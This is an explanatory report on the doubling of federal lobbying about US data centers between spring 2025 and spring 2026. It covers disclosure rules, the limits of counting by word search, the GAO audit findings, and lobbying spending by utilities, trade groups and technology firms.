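# The doubling of data center lobbying in the United States, 2025 to 2026

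## What federal lobbying reports record

More than 200 companies, associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the US federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025. Cama (2026) compiled these figures from the disclosure reports that paid lobbyists must file by law, and published them in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* for the news organization POLITICO.

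### Data centers and their electricity

A data center is a building full of servers, which are computers that store data and do computing for other machines. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) describes rows of racks with general-purpose processors and, for AI, graphics processors, along with fiber-optic cable to move data, backup power for outages, and cooling that must run constantly because the servers give off so much heat. The largest data centers, which the industry calls hyperscale, have at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet of floor space. A 100-megawatt (MW) hyperscale center uses about as much electricity in a year as 81,000 homes.

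Estimates of the number of data centers in the United States vary. Hatfield (2026), in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, puts the number in operation in February 2026 at more than 3,000, with at least 1,500 more in development. Scott cites an industry estimate of over 5,400 and notes that there is no standard definition of a data center.

The latest official figure for data centers' electricity use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the Department of Energy. In the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (192 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of all US electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of the total, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

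The laboratory estimates these numbers with a model. It uses industry shipment data to estimate how many servers and AI chips are in service, multiplies that by each unit's estimated power draw, and adds an allowance for cooling and other overhead. The model excludes cryptocurrency mining. The 2030 figure is sensitive to assumptions that are hard for outsiders to check. It rises by a fifth if the servers that answer AI users' requests run at heavier loads and use more power when idle than the laboratory assumes.

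The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, says that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use, so everyone in the debate was working from estimates throughout the period in which the lobbying doubled. New EIA surveys may lead to metered data. In March 2026 the agency began voluntary pilot surveys in three regions, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies running data centers. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on November 27 the agency proposed an annual national survey of every site of 1 MW or more, to start in 2027.

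### Who pays for new lines and power plants

A share of 4.7% may matter mainly because demand is growing. On the laboratory's figures, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. According to Facilities Dive, the EIA expects household demand to grow only about 0.5% in 2026 and again in 2027, while household prices keep rising. New demand on this scale needs new power plants and lines. Utilities build many of them and recover the cost through the rates they charge. State regulators approve rates for local customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees rates for interstate transmission. Someone must decide whether data centers pay for what they need or whether all ratepayers (anyone who pays a utility for electricity) share the cost.

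An example with invented numbers illustrates the stakes. A utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation to connect one data center, and recovers it over 30 years at $10 million a year (leaving out interest and profit). The data center buys 1 million megawatt-hours a year. All other customers together buy 9 million megawatt-hours a year, of which a typical household buys 10.

| Who is charged for the upgrade | Data center pays per year | All other customers pay per year | One household pays per year |
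|---|---|---|---|
| All ratepayers, by electricity bought | $1 million | $9 million | $10 |
| The data center alone | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

The choice of rule is worth $9 million a year to the data center and $10 a year to the household.

The household's bill may or may not go up, because the data center also helps pay for the grid that was there before. If the old grid costs $90 million a year, and the household's share was $100 before the data center came, its share stays at $100 when all customers split the old costs and the upgrade, since the data center takes on a tenth of the old costs. If the data center pays that tenth and the full cost of its own upgrade, the household's share falls to $90. If the upgrade costs twice as much and everyone shares it, the household pays $110. If everyone shares the original upgrade and the data center shuts down after ten years, the remaining customers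 take over its payments and the household's share rises to about $111.

A big new customer may hold bills down or push them up, depending on the cost of the upgrade, the rule for sharing it and how long the data center stays. A company can therefore truthfully claim the first possibility and a consumer group the second. Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities, told Cama that utilities want a structure that protects their ratepayers and still lets them serve data centers in a way that benefits the grid. In June 2026, FERC opened an inquiry into whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

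### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, as amended, requires paid federal lobbyists to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives and to report every quarter. Those two offices publish the working rules in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

Everything starts with an individual person. Someone who works for a client for pay becomes a lobbyist for that client by meeting two conditions:

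1. The person makes more than one lobbying contact for the client. A contact is a spoken, written or electronic message to a covered official on legislation, policy or similar business. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, staff of the Executive Office of the President, and the upper layer of appointees in the agencies. Two phone calls to two offices on the same day are enough.
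2. Lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time the person works for that client over any three-month period. Research and preparation count toward the 20% if the person means to use them in a contact.

A firm can do a good deal of lobbying without employing anyone who meets both conditions for being a lobbyist, which are talking to officials and spending at least 20% of one's time for a client on lobbying. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25% of his time on it but talks to none. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns. A chief executive who flies in to meet officials will usually fall below 20% too and so will not be named, although a registered company must include the cost of the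 trip in its reported expenses.

Registration also depends on how much money is involved. Since January 1, 2025, a lobbying firm has been exempt for any client that brings it no more than $3,500 of lobbying income in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists has been exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The earlier limits were $3,000 and $14,000. According to Inside Political Law, a blog of the law firm Covington, pay for anyone who meets the definition of a lobbyist will almost always exceed these sums, so the limits matter mostly to small organizations and to firms doing very little work for a client. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* lists the next change for January 2029. The same limits therefore apply to the spring quarters of 2025 and 2026, so a change in them cannot explain any of the rise between those quarters.

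An organization or firm that meets both tests has 45 days to register. Once registered, it is called a registrant and must file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, or on the next business day if the deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. Reports for April to June were due on July 21 in 2025 and July 20 in 2026. A registrant must keep filing until it formally ends its registration, so a firm that did no lobbying for a client during a quarter still files a report and ticks a box for no activity.

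Lobbying reports outnumber the clients they cover. A lobbying firm files a separate report for every client, and an organization with its own lobbyists files one report, as both registrant and client. A utility with an in-house team and three outside firms is therefore the client on four reports each quarter. Its own report must include what it paid the three firms, so anyone who adds up the four totals counts those fees twice.

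When an association lobbies, the Act treats the association, not its members, as the client. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association, therefore counts as one client, even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to it. Each of those companies counts as a separate client only if it also lobbies on its own behalf.

When a registrant fails to file, the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House notify it in writing. If they don't receive a proper answer within 60 days, they refer the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which can go to court. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest annual review by Congress's auditor, found that most filers could document what they had reported.

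### What the form asks for

The law requires every quarterly report, form LD-2, to be available online, according to the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports* page. Since mid-2026 the search site has been LDA.gov. One completed example is the *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Stacey Scholl signed on January 7, 2026, for the last quarter of 2025.

The first entry under lobbying activity is a general issue code, which the filer picks from a fixed list. The U.S. House of Representatives list has 79 codes, including ones for gambling, apparel and coinage, but none for data centers or artificial intelligence. Filers have to choose the closest code, which may be energy, utilities, the computer industry, science and technology, real estate, the environment or taxes, depending on what the client wants. Scholl's report lists two codes, ENG for energy and SCI for science.

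A free-text description of the specific issues follows. Scholl's report lists "Energy and technology policy related to data center operations and development" and repeats it under the second code. Finding data center lobbying requires searching this text, because a search by code would miss much of it and return a lot of unrelated lobbying.

How well a search for "data center" works depends on how filers describe their lobbying. Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, and a reader should be able to understand the issue from the report itself. Some registrants still give only numbers, according to the same guidance. A search can also miss reports that give a bill's title, because some titles, such as the Ratepayer Protection Act, one of the main data center bills of 2026, don't include the words "data center". Nor can a search distinguish a passing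 mention in a long list of topics from a client's chief concern.

The filer then lists the bodies its lobbyists contacted. Scholl's report names the Senate, the House, the Department of Energy, the Executive Office of the President and the White House science office. The form does not require more detail, so the report does not show which senators or committees the lobbyists contacted, or how often.

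The report then names the people who lobbied on each issue, in this case four under energy and three under science. The first time a lobbyist is listed for a client, the filer must also list any covered government post that person held in the previous 20 years. One of the four energy lobbyists had run the office of external affairs at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

Each report contains one dollar total, which the filer does not divide among issues. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, and an organization with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. Amounts under $5,000 are listed only as "less than $5,000", and larger amounts are rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, reported $3.5 million for the second quarter of 2026, the most of any energy company in Cama's review, but its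 filing does not show how much of that went to lobbying on data centers.

Two companies with identical operations in Washington can also report different totals, because organizations do not all use the same definition of lobbying. Some use the Act's definition, which excludes lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. Others may use the tax code's definition, which includes both, and the guidance does not allow them to subtract those costs.

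Filers also do not have to say which side they are on. The form has no field for it, and the guidance does not list it as required. A developer opposing the national moratorium bill and a campaigner supporting it can therefore file identical entries that give the bill's number and title and list the House and the Senate. Some filers do state their position. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that supports a halt to construction, wrote that it had advocated for a grant program on the local impact of data centers.

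## The July 2026 count of data center lobbying

Cama published the POLITICO count on July 28, 2026, eight days after the filing deadline. It includes two totals and some smaller figures for particular bills and for lobbying of the executive branch. One of the smaller figures is a number of reports, and the rest are numbers of organizations.

| Subject of the lobbying | Period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
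| Any data center issue | April to June 2026 | Organizations | More than 200 |
| Any data center issue | April to June 2025 | Organizations | Fewer than 100 |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | April to June 2026 | Organizations | About three dozen |
| Executive branch action | April to June 2026 | Organizations | More than 20 |
| GRID Act | April to June 2026 | Reports | More than a dozen |

The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making data centers pay for the new power supply they need, and the GRID Act would require new data centers to build their own power supply. Executive branch action includes FERC's proposals on connecting data centers to the grid and a nonbinding White House pledge on electricity costs. Cama writes that a bill for a national moratorium also got significant attention in the reports, but gives no number for it.

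Electric utilities were among the most active organizations. Whitney, the lobbyist for electric cooperatives and municipal utilities, told Cama that "almost all my clients are lobbying on this". Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Intel reported lobbying on data center legislation, as did real estate developers and construction unions. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club also lobbied.

Cama gives no exact totals, search terms or list of the organizations, and does not explain how the count treats a client with several lobbying firms. The reported totals imply at least a doubling, since the smallest increase that fits them is from 99 to 201. The real increase may be much larger. A rise from 70 to 240 would also fit, and would mean the number had more than tripled.

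What most of the 200 organizations lobbied on is also unclear. Cama describes them as lobbying on utility rates, a national moratorium and FERC's plans, but the figures for the Ratepayer Protection Act, the GRID Act and executive action add up to only 70 or 80 organizations, even if none overlap. Some of the others presumably named the moratorium bill. The rest probably listed smaller bills or a general phrase such as "data center issues", so the total depends heavily on how filers word their reports.

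### Reports, clients and lobbyists

Cama counts organizations, which the Lobbying Disclosure Act calls clients. Counting reports or lobbyists would give a different total. For example, a utility might have four in-house lobbyists and hire three outside firms, which assign three, two and five people to it. A small electric cooperative might hire only the first of those firms, which assigns it the same three people. If all the reports for a quarter contain the words "data center", the count is two organizations, five reports or 14 lobbyists.

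| What one counts | The utility alone | The utility and the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 4 | 5 |
| Registrants | 4 | 4 |
| Clients | 1 | 2 |
| Lobbyists | 14 | 14 |

Adding up the names on all five reports would give 17 lobbyists, but would count three people twice because they each appear on two reports. The total could be even higher, since a report repeats a lobbyist's name under every issue code the person worked on.

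The choice of unit also affects measured growth. If the utility filed only its own report in 2025 and hired the three firms in 2026, the number of reports would rise from one to four while the number of clients stayed at one. Google, a real client with more than one filer, files its own reports, and Off Hill Strategies, a lobbying firm in Florida, filed a separate *Lobbying Report* for it in 2025.

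Shimel (2026), in *Follow the Lobby Money*, counted reports, organizations and lobbyists for a single bill. Writing for the technology publisher Techstrong, Shimel looked for the Ratepayer Protection Act in the reports for April to June 2026 and found 53 reports from 50 organizations, naming 206 lobbyists. (The 206 are people who lobbied on one bill, and their closeness to Cama's 200 organizations is a coincidence.)

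In Shimel's figures, there were only 6% more reports than organizations. If Cama had mistakenly counted reports instead of organizations, and the same ratio held for data center lobbying in general, the double counting would have made the POLITICO total about 6% too high, far too little to explain a doubling. The ratio may be higher across all data center lobbying, because an outside firm can report lobbying on data centers without naming this bill.

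Counting clients requires some judgment about names. In 2026, GAO audited a report that a lobbying firm had filed for "Dentons US LLP on behalf of DeKalb County, Georgia". A program that only compares spellings would treat this as a different client from DeKalb County. Companies also change their names and lobby through subsidiaries, and someone has to decide whether each subsidiary counts as a separate organization.

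### What a word search catches and misses

A count of data center lobbying relies on filers' free-text descriptions of the specific issues they lobbied on. Under the instructions in the Clerk of the House's *Page Two*, filers must give a bill's number, its title and the sections that interest them, and must describe other issues in detail. Many filers are less precise, so a count wrongly includes some filings and misses others.

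Some word-search matches have little to do with building data centers in the United States. In *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada reviewed reports for the last quarter of 2025 for the news organization NOTUS. Google's own report, which showed $3.4 million of lobbying, mentioned data centers only in the phrase "foreign data centers", but a word search would still count it. By the spring of 2026 Google was also lobbying on the Ratepayer Protection Act, so it belongs in that quarter's total. A university asking for money for a climate data center would also match, but it should not be counted.

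Other matches are relevant, but data centers are only a small part of them. On July 20, 2026, Kenneth Lynch signed a *Lobbying Report* with entries under eight issue codes, on subjects ranging from coal ash to drones. Under energy, one lobbyist's list has 48 items, including "Data center issues generally". The list also includes the Ratepayer Protection Act and the GRID Act, so the client clearly belongs in the count, but it adds one to the total, the same as the Data Center Coalition.

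A search for "data center" finds some relevant reports only by chance. For example, a *Lobbying Report* that Tom Lawler signed on August 17, 2026 lists six bills under the heading "Powering AI", including the Ratepayer Protection Act. The report contains the words "data center" only in the title of another of the six, the Protecting Families from AI Data Center Energy Costs Act, so the search would have missed it if the client had not lobbied on that bill.

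Vague descriptions are harder to handle. One filer in the U.S. Senate database wrote "advanced computing infrastructure, high-performance data processing", which may well refer to data centers. A utility can write "energy infrastructure" or "load growth", meaning rising demand for electricity, and a search cannot show whether it meant data centers. A search would find the late 2025 report from Exelon, a utility company, because it mentioned "data center load growth matters", according to Larreal and colleagues.

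Cama found about three dozen organizations that named the Ratepayer Protection Act, while Shimel found 50 in the same quarter. The counts differ even though lobbying on a single bill should be easier to count, since the bill has a number. Shimel searched for both the number and the title, then removed false matches. Cama may have searched for only one of them, or may have searched before the last reports came in. Cama did not exclude all trade associations, because one of the article's examples is the Edison Electric Institute, an association of utilities. If this gap is typical, the POLITICO total is more likely to be too low than too high, but one bill is weak evidence for that.

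### Comparing two springs

Cama compared April to June 2026 with the same three months of 2025, which helps separate real growth from seasonal changes. Congress works to a yearly calendar, and some organizations lobby mainly when spending bills come up. The dollar thresholds for registration were also the same in both quarters, so they did not distort the comparison.

Search errors change the measured growth only if their rate differs between the two springs. Suppose a search found 95 organizations in 2025 and 210 in 2026. If a fifth of the matches in each year were irrelevant, the corrected totals would be 76 and 168, and the later total would still be 2.2 times the earlier one. If a fifth were irrelevant in 2026 and none were in 2025, the increase would shrink from 121% to 77%.

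The wording of reports is one source of error that probably did change. By 2026 data centers were a prominent political issue and the subject of several bills, so an electric cooperative that wrote "load growth" in 2025 may have written "data centers" a year later to describe much the same conversations. If 20 organizations did this, the 2025 total in the example should be 115, and the increase falls to 46%. The increase would disappear only if the 2025 search had missed 73 organizations, nearly as many as it found. That seems unlikely, but checking it would require reading 2025 reports that do not contain the phrase.

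Late reports could have the opposite effect. By July 2026, filers had had a year to submit late or corrected reports for spring 2025, but only about a week for spring 2026. If Cama searched for both quarters that month, the 2026 total is slightly too low by comparison.

An organization that is new to the count may have lobbied in Washington for decades. Whitney's remark suggests that some of the growth comes from cooperatives and municipal utilities that already employ a lobbyist and are adding data centers as a subject. In the example, the uncorrected total rises by 115. If 85 of those organizations had already filed reports on other subjects in 2025, only 30 would be new to federal lobbying. Cama's figures do not separate newcomers from organizations that added a topic. Hiring a lobbyist for the first time is stronger evidence of commitment because it costs money, while an organization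 that already pays one can add data centers at little or no extra cost.

The number of organizations also doesn't show how much each one lobbies. The Data Center Coalition filed reports in both springs, so it presumably adds one to each total, but its reported federal lobbying spending rose by 284% from one spring to the next, according to Shimel.

### The 2026 audit

The POLITICO count can be no more accurate than the reports it is based on. For its latest annual audit, published on June 30, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) randomly selected 101 quarterly reports from those covering July 2024 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed the filers and asked for written evidence of what they had reported.

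GAO drew the sample from 71,497 reports, about 18,000 a quarter, each with at least $5,000 of lobbying income or expenses. The 200 organizations in the POLITICO count are therefore a small part of federal lobbying, even if many of them appear on several reports.

The share of filers with documents ranged from 80% to 94%, depending on the part of the report.

| Part of the report | Filers with documents for all of it |
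|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue codes | 87% |
| Contact with the Senate | 84% |
| Contact with the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies contacted | 81% |
| Names of lobbyists | 80% |

The percentages for the Senate, the House and the agencies apply only to reports that listed such contacts. These are estimates for all reports, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for federal agencies. The law does not require lobbyists to keep documents, so a filer without them may have reported accurately. The official guidance only recommends keeping evidence of income and expenses for six years. Still, filers corrected nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them.

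The weakest result was for lobbyists' past government jobs, which GAO estimates 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The auditors looked up each lobbyist's career on firms' websites and in LegiStorm, a commercial database, and asked the filers about any job that seemed to be missing.

Undisclosed government jobs affect claims about who the lobbyists are, but not the number of clients. Shimel found that 25 of the 206 lobbyists on the Ratepayer Protection Act (about 12%) had disclosed earlier government posts. The true share is probably higher, because GAO found omissions in reports, and a filer can lawfully leave out a post already listed for the same client.

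GAO checked the issue codes but published no figures on the accuracy of the free-text descriptions, where the words "data center" appear. This is the audit's main limitation for the POLITICO count, because a filer could have documents supporting every code and still describe the lobbying too vaguely for a search to find it. GAO also did not look for people who should have registered but didn't, or check whether filers had reported all their lobbying. The law that orders the audit does not require either.

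The audit's coverage is a poor fit in other ways. It ends in June 2025, so it covers only the earlier of Cama's two quarters. It leaves out reports of less than $5,000, such as the one Food & Water Watch filed in 2026. Its sample of 101 reports on all subjects also cannot show whether filers who lobby on data centers are more or less careful than others.

Filers have little reason to fear punishment for a vague description. The US Attorney's Office received 12,391 referrals for the years 2016 to 2025, all for missing reports. Filers had resolved about 46% of these by December 2025, and officials did not tell GAO of any civil or criminal action against a lobbyist that year.

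### How to repeat the count

Anyone can make a similar count at LDA.gov. The search form is enough for a quick check, but a full count is easier with downloaded records, which are available through an interface that the site's *Download API* page points to. The U.S. Senate's *Terms of Service for Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Document Downloads* allow 15 requests a minute, or 120 for users who register for a key. Links in earlier articles may no longer work, because the Senate planned to close its older database after July 31, 2026.

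1. Select the reports for the second quarter of 2026 and search the descriptions of specific issues for "data center", "data-center" and "datacenter". Apify's *Lobbying Disclosure Scraper*, a commercial tool that draws on the same records, can filter them by year, period and issue text.
2. Search for the main bills by title and by number, and keep these results in a separate list. Try several spellings, because filers are inconsistent. The report that Lynch signed has both "H.R. 3616" and "HR. 3628" in a single list. Searching for "GRID" alone would also bring up the GRID Power Act, which is a different bill.
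3. Keep only the latest version of each report. The database stores a correction as a separate record, as with a U.S. Senate record from late 2025 that carries the label "4th Quarter - Amendment".
4. Read every match and remove the irrelevant ones according to a written rule, which should settle in advance what to do with an entry like "foreign data centers".
5. Group the reports by client and merge the different versions of a client's name. Then count reports, clients and lobbyists separately.
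6. Do the same for the second quarter of 2025, with the same search terms and the same rule.
7. Look up each client from 2026 in the 2025 reports, to find out whether it is new to lobbying or had already lobbied on other subjects.

The Ratepayer Protection Act dates from 2026, so no report from the spring of 2025 could mention it. Counting organizations found only through the title or number of a new bill will overstate the growth in data center lobbying. Comparing only the general phrases is fairer, because filers could have used them in either year.

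None of these steps finds the vague entries. To estimate how many there are, one can read a random sample of the energy and utility reports that did not match. If a quarter had 3,000 such reports and 4 in a sample of 200 concerned data centers, the estimate would be 2%, or about 60 missed reports, though it would be rough with so few cases. Sampling both springs would also show whether filers had merely changed their wording.

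Anyone who publishes the result should give the download date, because late reports and corrections keep changing the totals. The Senate's terms also require a statement that its records office cannot vouch for the analysis. A new count of 180 or 250 would not prove Cama wrong, since it might use different search terms or a later download.

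## Other tallies of lobbyists, clients and spending

The POLITICO count covers only two quarters, so it cannot show when data center lobbying began to rise. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI, covered a longer period. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts the lobbyists who named data centers in reports filed with the House from 2020 through 2025. The number rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025.

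### Public Citizen's six-year count

The search for AI lobbying included any report that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers or one of a few related terms, such as facial recognition. About 90% of the AI lobbyists in 2025 were included because their reports mentioned "artificial intelligence" or a variant such as "AI", so the AI totals are a poor measure of data center lobbying. In the table, a pair is one lobbyist working for one client.

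| Year | Lobbyists naming data centers | Lobbyists naming any AI issue | Clients naming any AI issue | Pairs on any AI issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 61 | 1,311 | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 57 | 1,269 | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 68 | 1,332 | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 74 | 2,210 | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 153 | 3,101 | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 406 | 3,570 | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The number of data center lobbyists barely changed until 2023, doubled in 2024 and rose by another 165% in 2025. It rose 497% in total from 2022 to 2025, the figure given in the study's PDF. The web version by Tanglis and O'Grady gives 449% for the same period, which does not match their data. The growth from 2023, when there were 74 lobbyists, is 449%, so the most likely explanation is that someone used the wrong starting year.

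AI lobbying grew rapidly before data center lobbying did. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the number of AI lobbyists grew by 66%, while the number of lobbyists naming data centers rose from 68 to 74. In 2025, the number of AI lobbyists grew by 15% and the number naming data centers by 165%. The share of AI lobbyists who named data centers rose from about 5% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The 406 lobbyists who named data centers in 2025 were about 3% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists counted that year by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

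The yearly totals count everyone who lobbied at least once in the year, whether they appear in a single report or in all four quarters. The number active in any one quarter is therefore probably lower than 406.

Public Citizen counted lobbyists and POLITICO counted clients, but the two figures can be roughly compared. AI issues as a whole had about 3.5 lobbyists per client in 2025, and Shimel's figures for the Ratepayer Protection Act work out to 4.1. At those ratios, Public Citizen's 406 lobbyists would correspond to roughly 100 to 115 clients over the whole of 2025. That is consistent with Cama's count of fewer than 100 in one quarter of that year, since some clients lobby for only part of a year. The ratios come from other subjects, however, and could be well off for data centers.

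### Lobbyists, clients and pairs

Tanglis and O'Grady found that from 2022 to 2025, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 168%, the number of clients by 237% and the number of lobbyist-client pairs by 265%.

In the earlier example, a utility and an electric cooperative share three lobbyists, so there are two clients, 14 lobbyists and 17 pairs. If the cooperative hires two more of the utility's lobbyists, the number of pairs rises to 19, while the numbers of clients and lobbyists stay the same.

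Much of the growth in AI lobbying came from the same lobbyists taking on more clients, which a count of lobbyists does not capture. The average AI lobbyist had 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. A count of clients also leaves out growth when companies that already lobby assign more people to AI, but this effect was smaller. The average rose from 5.5 to 6.0 lobbyists per client.

Tanglis and O'Grady prefer pairs because they reflect both kinds of growth. But a pair can represent a full-time job or a few phone calls. Filers also list lobbyists by issue code rather than topic. If a utility lists ten people under energy and only one handles data centers, a search of the report can still turn up ten data center lobbyists. The same problem affects the count of 406.

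On data centers specifically, Tanglis and O'Grady published only the number of lobbyists. Their count of clients lobbying on AI, which more than tripled in three years, is the closest match to what Cama counted, but it covers AI rather than data centers. In that count, they merged some subsidiaries with their parent companies, for instance treating the driverless car company Waymo as part of Google.

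The breakdown by type of client also covers AI as a whole. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' association, had 38. The shares may differ for data centers, where environmental groups and construction unions are active.

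This word search misses vague entries, as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge. It also misses groups too new to have filed. In November 2025 several companies announced the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Google, ExxonMobil, Duke Energy and the data center operator QTS. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves chair it. As of February 2026 the coalition had not appeared in any lobbying report.

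### The Data Center Coalition's spending

Spending could in principle show how much each organization lobbies, which a head count cannot. The Data Center Coalition is the easiest case because it exists to represent companies that build and run data centers. Neugarten, writing for OpenSecrets, gives its federal lobbying spending for the first three quarters of 2025, and Larreal and colleagues give the fourth. Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026, also from OpenSecrets.

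| Quarter | Federal lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $123,000 |
| April to June 2025 | $125,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $360,000 |
| October to December 2025 | More than $500,000 |
| January to March 2026 | $420,000 |
| April to June 2026 | About $480,000 (calculated) |

The last figure is inferred from the 284% increase Shimel found between the two springs. If Shimel measured the increase from the same $125,000, the Coalition spent $480,000 in spring 2026.

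On these figures, nearly all of the increase came in the second half of 2025. Spending nearly tripled in the summer, rose again in the fall, and has since stayed between $400,000 and a little over $500,000 a quarter. The law firm Akin Gump registered to lobby for the Coalition effective July 3, 2025, at about the time of the first jump. Comparing spring 2025 with spring 2026 captures the whole rise, because the first came before it and the second after. A comparison of summers would show a much smaller increase. If the Coalition spent another $480,000 between July and September 2026, that would be 33% more than a year earlier.

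Larreal and colleagues also write that the $500,000 total for late 2025 included $50,000 spent specifically on data center lobbying. This is puzzling because the quarterly report has no space for dividing money among issues, and a data center association is unlikely to spend nine-tenths of its lobbying budget on something else. The $50,000 is most likely the whole amount on one outside firm's report. Tanglis and O'Grady cite a report for that quarter by Crossroads Strategies, a firm that lobbied the Executive Office of the President for the Coalition. If the $50,000 is a fee of this kind, the separate figure reflects how one firm worded its report, and the rest of the $500,000 probably went to data center lobbying too.

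The Coalition spends much less on lobbying than its members do. Amazon alone spent $4.4 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as the Coalition, although it lobbied on many subjects.

### Utilities

US utilities were on course to spend $150 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 14% more than the $132 million of 2024 and the most since 2010, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025), which uses OpenSecrets data. Dan Auble, a researcher at OpenSecrets, said in the article that the power sector was now roughly level with oil and gas, hospitals and the securities industry.

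Some of the increase is surely related to data centers. Larreal and colleagues found them mentioned in the reports of many utilities for the last quarter of 2025, including Dominion Energy in Virginia, FirstEnergy in Ohio and Puget Sound Energy in Washington State. The Edison Electric Institute spent $2.33 million that quarter, Exelon $460,000 and American Electric Power, a large utility in the Midwest, $360,000. But utilities had other reasons to lobby in 2025, as the headline's reference to clean energy suggests. American Electric Power, for example, also lobbied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and only part of its $360,000 concerned data centers.

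Suppliers to data centers raise the same problem. Ecolab, which sells cooling and water services, reported more than $400,000 for the quarter, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, reported $330,000. Siemens reported almost $1 million, but automation and fire safety for data centers are only part of what it sells.

### Technology companies and AI developers

The companies that build the most data centers are among the biggest spenders on lobbying in Washington, and their totals have changed little. The table shows spending in millions of dollars, drawn from three Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and from a review by Issue One, a political reform group, that covers spring 2026. Dashes mark quarters for which these four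 sources give no figure.

| Company | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Nearly 6 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | – | About 3 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | – | 1.6 | 1.97 |

Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported for the news site Semafor that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September 2026. That was 2% more than a year before. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent about $900,000 less than in the same quarter of 2025, according to Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*.

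Lobbying spending grew most steeply at the AI developers, which started from much less. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. However, in the spring of 2026 it lobbied mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). An increase in an AI company's lobbying spending is therefore weak evidence that it is lobbying more on data centers.

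Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) puts spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations at $41 million for the first half of 2026, up 8% from $38 million a year earlier. This widely quoted total for "Big Tech" appears to omit Amazon, one of the largest owners of data centers, which reported lobbying on them by name in late 2025. The release does not mention Amazon, and the second-quarter amounts it lists come to almost $21 million. Adding the $20 million that Munis gives for the first quarter accounts for the whole $41 million without Amazon, which spends more than $4 million a quarter.

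Spending figures for a single company can also differ a good deal between sources. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios reports $2.9 million for Google, while Munis reports $4.13 million for its parent, Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries. For the last quarter of 2025, Axios reports $890,000 for OpenAI, while Larreal and colleagues report more than $1 million.

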